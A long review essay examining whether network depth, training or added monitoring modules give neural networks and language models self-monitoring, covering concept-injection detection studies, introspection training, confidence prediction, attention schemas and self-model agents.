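Extra depth can help a network monitor itself only if its later layers work on the results of earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time while the model worked through school mathematics problems, then measured how much later layers' computations changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed them considerably, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and almost none on the processing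 of later tokens.

The second half still mattered for the current token. Its layers mostly made small adjustments to the probabilities of possible next words, largely independently of each other. Such adjustments could improve a model's calibration, because they change how much probability it gives its answer. But they don't look much like one layer reaching a result, another assessing it and a third acting on the assessment.

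Csordás and colleagues found that models did not rely more on their later layers for harder problems. Their measure of this reliance stayed about the same as mathematics problems got harder and as questions required more steps, with 20 examples at each level. They also compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with the 14B model by training linear maps to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, such as halfway up both models. The deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers.

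Among 132 open base models, deeper ones did score higher on standard benchmarks, even when the researchers controlled for other factors related to scale. The extra layers may make the same computation more accurate by dividing it into smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for step-by-step processing in Llama without success, but their tests may have missed some of what later layers do. The "spider" swaps by Gurnee and colleagues pointed to that kind of processing in Claude.

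*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* extends the finding to Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, assistants and models trained to reason. All of them underused their depth, and neither size nor type of training made much difference. These models all began with conventional pretraining, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examined networks that start shallow and gain layers during pretraining. On a simple reasoning task, an ordinary network reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown networks' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer.

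The goal of training also affects how networks use their depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports on GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes that were trained further on a task about relations. Models that could specialise freely used more layers on harder cases and settled on plausible answers in earlier layers on easy ones. This pattern was less clear in models that had to keep their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, whereas a Llama model with only some extra training mostly did not. A network could therefore use spare layers to monitor itself if its training rewarded using them.

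Signals about a model's own accuracy often peak well before the last layer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on every layer of a 36-layer, 8-billion-parameter model that predicts future events. The probes separated right forecasts from wrong ones best at layers 19 to 24. They reached an AUROC of about 0.76 even before the model began to reason. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered several model families and sizes, probes were usually best calibrated between layers 16 and 24 and often got worse toward the end. Later layers apparently add little to the signal, but the model may still need some of them to turn it into an answer such as "I'm not sure".

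### Changing depth without changing the weights

Looped transformers come closest to isolating depth because they reuse their layers, which lets researchers add steps without adding parameters. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) ran two such models, Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B, for one to eight loops. They asked the models to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether replies to users were safe, and trained probes to make the same judgments from the models' activations.

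With more loops, the models' stated judgments generally became more accurate while the probes slowly became less accurate, so the gap between the two narrowed. The extra loops improved the models' use of the information in their activations but may have made that information harder to read.

Chen and colleagues call the stated judgments self-verification, but the answers to the mathematics problems came from a different model, Qwen3-235B. Checking another model's answer requires mathematical ability but no knowledge of one's own processing, so this part of the experiment doesn't measure self-monitoring.

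The researchers also repeated Lindsey's injection test with 50 concepts and 64 trials for each. The models detected injections somewhat more often when they ran for more loops, mainly when the injection came near the final loop. Running more loops made them better at naming the concept only when it was injected in the final loop. If the extra loops had let the model examine its earlier states, an injection in the second of eight loops should have been easier to recognise, because six loops remained to process it. An injection in the final loop is also most likely to push the concept straight into the answer.

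This is some evidence that extra steps don't produce introspection by themselves. But it comes from one kind of looped model, and the number of loops was changed only after training. A network trained with eight loops from the start might learn to use them differently. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) makes a similar point about other looped models, in which the separate loops contributed almost nothing. Those models had received little training by current standards, so the loops might become useful with more training.

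No published study appears to have trained language models that differ only in depth and then measured their metacognition. The image experiments varied depth but measured calibration or prediction error, the language-model sweeps changed width and training along with depth, and the looped models shared one set of weights. *Beyond Depth Truncation* describes a controlled test of looped models that would pretrain one architecture twice on identical data, changing only how it uses its loops. At small scale, this would take several days on a single graphics processor. A similar test of ordinary transformers could compare networks of 12, 24 and 48 layers, once at equal width and once at equal size. It could use measures that correct for accuracy, and injection tests with controls for odd-looking text. Every network would also need the same post-training, since two Qwen models with identical layers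 differed by 38.5 points.

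## Whether training matters more than architecture

The best way to test whether what a network has learned matters more than its architecture is to keep the architecture fixed, change the training, and see whether self-monitoring changes. Some of the earlier evidence fits the view that training matters more. Two Qwen models with identical layers scored very differently at detecting injected concepts, failure-related words appeared in Claude's J-space far more often after post-training, and Hahami and colleagues trained a 16-layer model to locate injections it had previously missed. But these results don't show what training changed inside the networks.

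### Base models and post-trained models

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues looked for that change, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They repeated Lindsey's concept-injection test with 500 concepts. At the best setting, the post-trained model reported an injection in about 39% of trials with one and in none of the trials without. The base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one, but also in 42% of trials without. Both versions have 62 layers, so depth can't explain the difference.

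The researchers also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. After pretraining, the developers trained OLMo to imitate example answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. False alarms were still common after the imitation stage but fell to about zero after DPO, when the model still reported some real injections.

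Macar and colleagues gave OLMo several kinds of extra training to find out which part of DPO mattered. Training started from the imitation stage unless the table lists a different starting point. The score is the detection rate on trials with an injection minus the false-alarm rate.

| Extra training | Score, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
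| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating the worse answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The effect seems to depend on comparing better and worse answers, since imitating the better answers alone didn't help. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Leaving out any one subject preserved the effect, and training on any single subject produced at least some of it. Strong injections can make answers incoherent, and the grading counted incoherent answers as failures to detect the injection, which may partly explain the negative scores.

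### A circuit with a default of "no"

To see how the post-trained Gemma detects an injection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its average from trials without an injection. Replacing the output of any single attention layer made little difference. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

They then used a transcoder, a tool that rewrites this part of a layer as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In the later layers they found "gate" features, which push the answer toward "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Just after the injection layer they found "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates and become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes only weak evidence. Some are specific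 to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model stops defaulting to "No" and can report the injection.

This takes two stages because a gate has to switch off whether an injection pushes the activations one way or the opposite way. In simplified form, a feature outputs max(0, x), so it responds to a push in only one direction. Two carriers can cover both directions, and a gate in a later layer can subtract their outputs from a resting level, such as 3:

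gate = max(0, 3 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

Without an injection, x is 0 and the gate outputs 3. It outputs 1 when x is 2 or −2, and 0 when x is at least 3 or at most −3.

The main gate in Gemma behaved like this. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted each concept from the other, and injected the two differences separately. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs. A simple push toward "yes" along one direction couldn't explain this, because reversing it would push the model toward "no".

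Changing the features directly also changed the model's reports. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from trials without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into ordinary ones, the model falsely reported injections in up to 25% of cases. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injection, resetting the gates had much less effect on whether the model could name the concept. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities.

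The main gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, so post-training seems to have built most or all of the circuit, although Macar and colleagues don't know how. The size of the concept vectors did not explain which ones Gemma detected, so the circuit is more complex than the alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined, which reacts only to the size of a signal. It could still be a general alarm for unusual content that doesn't represent the model's own processing.

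### One added vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one layer on every input, and left Gemma's own connections unchanged. They trained the vector on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At layer 29, it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, with no false alarms. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse also raised detection considerably but slightly increased false alarms.

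The bias vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so any information about a particular injection has to come from the rest of the network. The post-trained model must already have carried much more of this information than its answers revealed, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found when they changed the prompt. Post-training may therefore have produced both the circuit that detects injections and a tendency to answer that there were none.

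### What a model learns before post-training

Some kinds of self-report don't depend on post-training. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B throughout pretraining on a task where it had to say which of nine sentences the researchers had altered internally, so chance accuracy was 11%. A probe was already 37% accurate on the untrained network. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, the probe was 98% accurate, but the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 90% of the time.

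So the architecture alone lets a disturbance leave a readable trace, and the model learns to report it during pretraining. These figures are for strong injections at the lowest layer. At layer 6, with the same relative strength, the finished base model was right only 38% of the time.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used meaningless disturbances, either setting random activations to zero or adding random noise. All eight models they tested could tell which of two sentences they had disturbed, with about 80% accuracy or more when the disturbance was strong enough. OLMo 3.1 32B did better than chance as a base model and exceeded 95% accuracy at every later stage of training.

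The same model, OLMo, did poorly when it saw only one sentence and had to say whether the researchers had disturbed it. The base version answered at chance, and the final version rarely said yes. DPO made the model more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads, but did not make it less sensitive to disturbances.

This reluctance could explain part of what Macar and colleagues found, since a model that rarely reports an injection gives few false alarms. But it can't explain everything, because a model that can't distinguish injected trials from normal ones will report injections equally often in both, however reluctant it is. After standard DPO, OLMo reported them 14 points more often on injected trials than on normal ones. Pretraining seems to be enough for comparing two sentences and finding the disturbed one, while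 judging a single case seems to need preference training as well.

### Perfect detection, little transfer

One possible objection to the training view is that training improves detection but teaches only a narrow skill. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman provide the best evidence for this in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained small adjustments to Gemma 3 27B on 300 injected concepts. They injected each concept only while the model read the prompt, so the injection could not steer the answer as the model wrote it.

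Before this training, Gemma reported an injection in 37% of the trials that had one and 75% of the trials that didn't. Macar and colleagues had found no false alarms in the same model using a different prompt, so its apparent ability depends heavily on the prompt's wording. After training, Gemma was right on every trial with 50 new concepts. A version also trained to name the concepts got 84.6% of the new ones right.

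Training on detection alone raised the share of concepts the model could name only from 0% to 2.6%. Thompson and colleagues also adapted Lindsey's test of whether a model can deliberately think, or avoid thinking, about a concept while copying a sentence. Neither kind of training led to a statistically significant improvement in this ability.

Finally, Thompson and colleagues asked the models about properties of an injected concept but told them not to name it. When asked whether the concept was a living thing, the model trained on detection answered "living" for popes, husbands, concrete and spears, as it had before training. The model trained on naming did no better, and sometimes named the concept despite the instruction. The researchers conclude that these "introspective" mechanisms may have little to do with an internal model of the self.

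Thompson and colleagues have stronger evidence for naming than for the other tasks. They used only six concepts for each question about properties, and training a model to give very short answers may have made it worse at following other instructions. The lack of improvement in control is less surprising if monitoring and control are separate abilities, as Nelson and Narens held. Thompson and colleagues cite work by Joshua Rivera and David Africa in which models trained to detect steering became less resistant to it, so better monitoring can accompany worse control. Thompson's group suggests training a model to control its representations first and then testing whether it detects injections better, because the need to control attention probably drove the development of introspection in humans.

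### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

Training can also target a more natural kind of self-monitoring. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test used categories that were not in the training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the models stated it in words before training, while the researchers read it from a trained probe afterward.

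Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They compared this with the model's consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model assigns 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

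The researchers trained the models to predict accuracy, but on unfamiliar subjects the predictions followed consistency more closely. One Qwen model's predictions on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident when it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when tested on science or medicine. The models learned to track consistency early in training and could still do so on new subjects, while their ability to track accuracy appeared later and did not transfer.

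Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state. Tracking accuracy is more like the knowledge of an outside observer who has learned which topics the model does poorly on. They argue that a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones, so it may be unable to detect its most confident errors from its own state.

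This study partly answers the objection that training teaches only a narrow skill, because the models learned a signal that also works on new subjects. But the signal may be first-order, such as the gap between two answers' scores. The training also left the models unable to answer the questions, so each became, in effect, a separate copy that predicted how the original model would perform.

### Models that explain their own computations

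In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on the results of experiments on their own internals. For example, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and trained it to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Training raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 9% to 83%. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen reached 58%. When the task was to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations, Qwen reached 64% and Llama 54%.

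Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, but another of their experiments suggests that the advantage may come from a shared activation format. They took directions from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models to describe what kind of text activates each one, such as the names of cities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own directions, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which has similar activations, scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The trained model also describes the original, unchanged model, not its own processing at that moment.

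Training can even produce apparent self-prediction by accident. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" after it was trained to answer 500 prompts with arbitrary words, though it was never trained on that question. But the model may simply have produced the word it had learned to associate with the prompt.

Such results matter less if a model has only memorised facts about itself. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn that memorised self-knowledge, such as "I am risk-seeking", may fail in new situations because training can't cover them all. A report that depends on the model's current state could still be right in those situations.

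One experiment suggests that training can tie a model's explanations to its current behaviour, even if some of the training explanations are inaccurate. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour on questions with hints while that behaviour was changing. When at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, the explanations it produced matched that behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither well.

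Researchers have also begun to train models to report changes in themselves. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an add-on module trained on many altered versions of one model and meant to let a new version describe how its behaviour differs from the original's. This approach partly fits the built-in view, because the module is added to the model and trained to produce self-descriptions.

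It is still uncertain how far these skills generalise. Most work on self-explanation uses hints, so researchers know in advance which input might matter and what effect it might have. A question such as why a model wrote insecure code has far more possible answers. A LessWrong post on training models to explain themselves says its authors know of no case where training on causal explanations generalised to a genuinely new task. Better training data might help. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zilu Tang and colleagues, which found that accurate reports about an internal signal can rely on other information that correlates with it. Training on cases where researchers had directly altered the signal reduced this problem.

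### Whether depth limits what training can achieve

Supporters of the scale view can accept these results and still argue that depth limits what training can achieve. For instance, Gemma's detection circuit needs at least two stages after the injection. Detection also worked best for injections in the middle layers, which leave enough later layers for these stages.

Yax and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly by repeating their training with the probe halfway up each network and the same number of trained parameters. The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictions still followed consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, however, the Qwen model's predictions no longer correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.86) than with consistency (0.88). The model apparently needed something from the later layers to learn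 to predict its own accuracy.

But the lower half of a deep network differs from a shallow network because it learned during pretraining to prepare information for the layers above it. A network built with half as many layers from the start would have had to produce answers by itself, and might have developed the missing signal at an earlier layer.

Depth seems to matter less for detecting disturbances, since 16 layers were enough for the Llama model that Hahami and colleagues trained. It could matter more when monitoring can begin only after a long calculation. Even then, extra layers alone would not be enough, as Gemma's base model shows.

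## Networks built with a part that monitors the rest

Gemma's post-training produced a detection circuit that nobody designed. Other researchers have deliberately given a network an extra part that reads some of its processing and produces a bet, a confidence estimate or a prediction. Most of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the extra part is easy to remove.

Adding a monitoring part gives a network more connections, and usually more training, so the network may do better for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. To support the view that self-reference must be built in, it should outperform a plain network of the same size, with the same training, on a measure of metacognition. A higher score on the task itself may only mean that the network is better at the task.

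### A network that bets on another network's answers

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, built pairs of networks to imitate people who bet on their own decisions. One of these people had blindsight, meaning he could often locate things in the blind part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. When the stimuli were faint, he located them well above chance but bet poorly.

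In the simulation of this patient, a first-order network learns to reproduce the pattern it receives, and its most active output unit counts as its answer. A row of comparator units subtracts each output from the matching input. A second-order network takes these differences as input and places a high or low bet. If the input is (0, 1, 0), an output of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) leaves small differences, which favour a high bet. With an output of (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the answer is still right because the middle unit is the most active, but the differences are large and favour a low bet.

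The researchers trained the second-order network to bet high on right answers and low on wrong ones. Its bets do not return to the first-order network. Pasquali and colleagues assume that such a monitor could also control the level below it, but they did not explore this. They also chose not to cut the link between the two networks, since that would obviously have separated the bets from the answers. Instead they added noise to the input. These are the averages for 15 networks:

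| Input | Right answers | High bets on right answers | High bets on wrong answers | Good bets overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 63% | 23% | 66% |
| Noisy | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 48.5% |

A good bet is a high one on a right answer or a low one on a wrong answer. Pasquali and colleagues treat a rate of 48.5% good bets as chance and conclude that the networks with noisy input, like the patient, failed to bet well. But these networks were four times as likely to bet high on a right answer as on a wrong one. Their AUROC works out at about 0.64, compared with 0.70 for clear input. The noise made them much too cautious but only somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A network that always bet high, without any monitoring, would have made more good bets than either group.

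A further simulation tested whether the second-order network could monitor performance on unfamiliar material. The researchers first trained both networks on random patterns. They then froze the second-order network, reset the first-order one and trained it on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. After brief training, the first-order network was right 72% of the time, and the second-order network bet high on 51% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After longer training, the first-order network was right 98% of the time, and the second-order network bet high on 65% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. The second-order network had not been trained on the grammar, so it had learned something more general than which patterns deserved high bets.

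It could do this because the task was to reproduce the input, so the correct output was always available for comparison. A question about the capital of Australia doesn't contain its answer, so the same method couldn't show that "Sydney" is wrong. The comparator also assesses the first-order network's performance from inputs and outputs alone, so it has no privileged access, and an outside observer could do the same subtraction.

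In a third simulation, of a card game with four decks, the second-order network did receive input from the first-order network's hidden units. It learned to bet high on cards that would win. When it learned slowly, betting improved later than deck choice, as it does in people. Pasquali and colleagues accept that this monitor does not represent how accurate the first-order network's knowledge is, and it may simply have learned which decks pay.

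None of the three simulations includes a plain network that learned both to answer and to bet. Pasquali and colleagues argue against models that derive confidence from the same signal as the answer, saying that a separate comparison is more flexible. Their results show that a second network can learn to monitor a first one, but don't rule out that a single network could learn to monitor itself.

### Showing a network where its attention is

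Several groups have built networks with an attention schema, the simplified model of attention that Graziano thinks the brain uses. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a network with three layers of 200 units to catch a falling ball. The ball is a single black pixel on a 10 × 10 grid. At every step, random noise turns about half of the other pixels black, except inside a 3 × 3 spotlight that the network can move. The network earns 5 points for keeping the ball in the spotlight for all ten steps and 2 more for catching it, and it loses points for mistakes.

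The schema is a second grid that shows the spotlight's exact location. The researchers supply it as an input, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The network uses the grid to decide where to move the spotlight, and the grid shows the new position at the next step.

Trained networks scored about 3.5 for tracking the ball and 0.8 for catching it. Both scores fell sharply when the researchers blanked the schema after training, but the networks had already learned to rely on it, so networks that had a blank schema from the start are a more informative comparison. These were the same size and played the same 150,000 training games, but scored only about 0.4 for tracking, even though they could in principle have found the spotlight by looking for a clean patch in the noisy picture.

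In this experiment, a network with a built-in self-model controlled attention better than a plain network of equal size and training. Controlling attention is closer to metacognition than sorting pictures is. However, the schema describes only where the spotlight is and does not assess how well the network is tracking. Wilterson and Graziano also grant that a network with more units or layers might have managed without a schema, but they did not test one.

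Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether designers have to fill in the schema themselves. They kept the second grid but put a square in it that the network could move as it liked. The square started at the spotlight's position, and nothing rewarded the network for keeping it there. The highest possible scores in this version were 4 for tracking and 2 for catching:

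| Second grid | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Square that the network moves itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Exact copy of the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Network's own square, moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Network's own square, removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No square at any time | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The networks with their own square did as well as the one with a perfect copy. The square did not follow the spotlight exactly, but it helped locate it. A separate network could work out the spotlight's location 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone, and 81% of the time from the picture and the square together.

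This result falls between the built-in view and the training view. The designers set aside a heavily constrained space, one square with three possible moves, and training turned it into a self-model without a training target that required one. The square may also have worked partly as a memory. Wilterson and Graziano's network stored every earlier picture, but this one did not, so the square was one of its few ways to carry information from one step to the next. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network, or one with a memory, might infer the spotlight's location from the picture alone. The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was easy to see, and moving the square at random did little harm to performance.

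### Learning to predict one's own attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, used transformer-style attention and had the network learn its attention schema. A recurrent module predicts the output of the attention layer, and training penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the actual output. The module also produces a mask of zeros and ones that can switch off individual attention scores, so it can change the attention it predicts.

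The researchers tested groups of agents that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. They compared the schema with four other designs. One had attention alone, and the other three added the same type of recurrent module before, after or alongside attention but did not use it to model attention. These three make the comparison fairer because they also have an extra module. The schema agents earned the highest rewards, but Liu, Bolotta and colleagues call the advantage marginal and the results preliminary. They also tried removing the mask or applying it to the agent's actions or to the output of attention. The best results came from masking the attention scores and from a variant that chose actions using the module's prediction of attention. These results are all task rewards, so they don't show whether an agent could tell when it was doing badly.

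Farrell, Ziman and Graziano adapted this design to photographs in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Their networks learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and self-prediction made up 5% of the training objective. The networks with an attention schema were no better at telling the objects apart than those without one.

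The schema did help when one network had to judge another's attention. The researchers recorded attention patterns from a "sender" network and scrambled half of them. They then trained the last part of a "receiver" network to tell real patterns from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Receivers were right 80.9% of the time when both networks had a schema, 70.6% when only the sender had one, 54.6% when only the receiver had one and 52.8% when neither did. A schema therefore made a network somewhat better at judging another's attention, but its larger effect was to make the network's own attention easier to judge.

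Part of the sender's advantage may come from the mask. The patterns recorded from schema networks had already passed through it, so some of their scores were zero. That could make scrambling easier to spot even if the network had not learned to predict its own attention. A sender with a mask but no self-prediction would have tested this.

Farrell and colleagues checked whether the extra parts helped with learning in general. They retrained the networks on a different pair of objects, and again the schema made no significant difference. This is good evidence against a general benefit of added complexity. A stronger test would compare the schema with an equally large module trained on something other than attention, because that module might also have helped with attention patterns.

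In Farrell and colleagues' last experiment, two networks coloured a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner stayed cautious. They infer that the schema mainly made a network predictable to others. That may be useful in a team, but it doesn't measure what the network can detect in itself.

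### Learning to predict one's own activations

A network can also learn to predict its activations directly. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, did this with networks that recognised handwritten digits, sorted small colour images or judged whether film reviews were positive. They added outputs that estimate the activations of a chosen layer, and trained each network to reduce

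L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ(â − a)²

L_c is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, a stands for the n actual activations, and â stands for the predicted ones. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each part contributes to the total.

The network can lower the last term by making better predictions or by making its activations easier to predict. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for half of the images and 5 for the other half, and the prediction is always 3. The average squared error is 4. If training changes the unit's outputs to 1 and 2, a constant prediction of 1.5 has an error of 0.25, although the network is no better at predicting which images will get the higher output.

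The networks did become simpler. The connection strengths in their last layer were less spread out, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used fell. Accuracy barely changed on digits and images and rose slightly on film reviews, but it collapsed in the smallest digit networks when training gave too much weight to self-prediction.

Premakumar and colleagues compared complexity fairly, because they first deleted the added outputs, leaving networks of identical structure. But they did not test metacognition, and the design gives little reason to expect any. Nothing in the network uses the predictions, so deleting them doesn't change any classification. In the digit and film-review networks, the output layer also takes input directly from the layer it has to predict, so it could succeed by copying the activations. A network could predict its activations perfectly this way and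 still have no signal for when its answer is wrong.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way should also be better at predicting others and easier for others to predict. Normandale and colleagues report this as a demonstrated result, but it was only a proposal. They also cite the ball-catching experiments as evidence of better cooperation, although those agents played alone.

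A self-model is more useful when part of the system uses it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes earlier robots that learned a model of their own body from their movements and sensor readings. One robot used its model to recover after its body changed. This is a form of monitoring and control, but of the robot's body rather than its own processing.

### Switching off a self-model

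*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) is the only one of these studies that measures how well an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and then removes the self-model. The agents move through a small grid world, see a faint cue and later report which of two types it was. On half of the trials, they also state a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which gains a point if the report is right and loses one if it is wrong.

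All the main agents share the same visual network. One version adds a workspace of four memory slots that the part choosing actions can read. Another adds a self-model to the workspace. The self-model's input is 89 numbers that describe the agent's recurrent state, the contents of the workspace, the agent's scores for each action and two measures of uncertainty, so it has no direct access to the world. The confidence output takes input only from the self-model and is trained to predict whether the agent's next report will be right. In the confidence experiment, the self-model doesn't influence the report.

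Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros. Averaged over 20 trained agents, accuracy went from 88.5% to 88.2%, while the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Phua compares this to blindsight, because the agents could still do the task but their confidence no longer reflected how well they were doing.

Most of this result follows from the wiring. The confidence output received input only from the self-model, so without it the output was nearly the same number, about 0.54, on every trial. The reports did not depend on the self-model, so its loss could hardly change them. The experiment confirms that the confidence signal passed through the self-model, but any part in that position would have been just as necessary.

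The agents without a self-model were never trained to report confidence, so their chance-level AUROC doesn't show that they couldn't have learned to. A better comparison would be an agent with the same training as the self-model agents, but whose confidence output takes the recurrent state and the workspace directly as input. Phua did compare the self-model with a standard statistical summary of the same complexity, and the self-model's AUROC was about 5 points higher, which suggests that the learned module adds a little. In one agent whose confidence was no better than chance, a simple probe of the workspace did better than the self-model.

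Phua also removed the workspace and left the self-model in place. The AUROC fell to 0.49, so the monitor did not become falsely confident when it had nothing to monitor. With the workspace intact, the self-model was good at ranking reports by reliability, but agents in this test seldom used it to avoid a bet, declining only about 4%.

In a memory task, agents with all four workspace slots got both cues right on 99.5% of trials, those with two slots on 28.1%, and those with none on 0%. Here too, accuracy fell because the researcher had built the network so that the cues could pass only through the workspace.

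Some results were unexpected. Noise at about 4% of the signal's strength reduced the accuracy of agents with only a workspace to 75%, while agents that also had a self-model stayed above 80% with noise at 50%. The agents with a self-model were just as robust when Phua switched it off and let their actions depend on the workspace alone, so the protection came from something else about their design or training, possibly the additional confidence training. In a small follow-up with five agents per design, replacing the self-model with an ordinary compressing layer did not provide the same protection, so the cause is still unclear.

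Phua also expected that a workspace might make an agent's response to a disturbance more complex by connecting the agent's parts more closely. A similar measure in people is higher when they are awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. The agent with a workspace scored 0.33, lower than a simple feedforward agent (0.84) and a recurrent one (0.78). The workspace may make different parts of the agent respond in similar ways, and a repetitive response counts as less complex.

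Phua leaves comparisons with equal numbers of parameters to future work, along with the question of whether an agent could learn accurate confidence from rewards alone. In these experiments, the confidence output learned from labels that marked each report right or wrong. The study shows that a designed monitor can work well, but not that a plain network of the same size would fail.

### Confidence heads for language models

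Engineers can add a similar part, called a confidence head, to a language model. It is a small extra output that estimates from the model's activations how likely the model's answer is to be right. To train it, they need a set of questions the model has answered, with each answer marked right or wrong.

A confidence head that only engineers read is a probe. It can be very useful for deciding which answers to trust, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour. If software around the model uses the confidence score to withhold an answer or send it to a person, the whole system monitors and controls its own processing, but the model still doesn't. For the model to do so, it has to receive the score and act differently as a result. The accuracy predictors that Yax and colleagues trained don't meet this condition, because each was in effect a separate copy of the model.

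Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that adding modules with metacognitive functions to language models can improve the models' performance and learning. They describe research on the subject as sparse and fragmented. Much of it relies on prompting models to reflect, which adds no part to the network. None of the small-network studies tested a modern language model, and Phua names language models as a next step.

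To be useful, an added monitor also has to improve on more existing signals in a language model than in a small network. A plain language model's token probabilities already separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and an internal confidence signal seems to influence whether Gemma 3 27B abstains.

A fair experiment would start from two copies of one model and give them the same questions and the same information about which answers were right. One copy would have a separate monitor whose output returns to the model, and the other would have the same number of extra parameters spread through its ordinary layers. Researchers could compare how well each copy's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects, and how often each withholds or corrects a wrong answer. They could also replace the monitor's output with its output from a different question. This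 would give the model a plausible but wrong confidence, and show whether it was using the monitor's assessment. Setting the output to zero, as Phua did, might disrupt the model simply because it had never received zeros before.

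## Networks and agents that feed their output or state back to themselves

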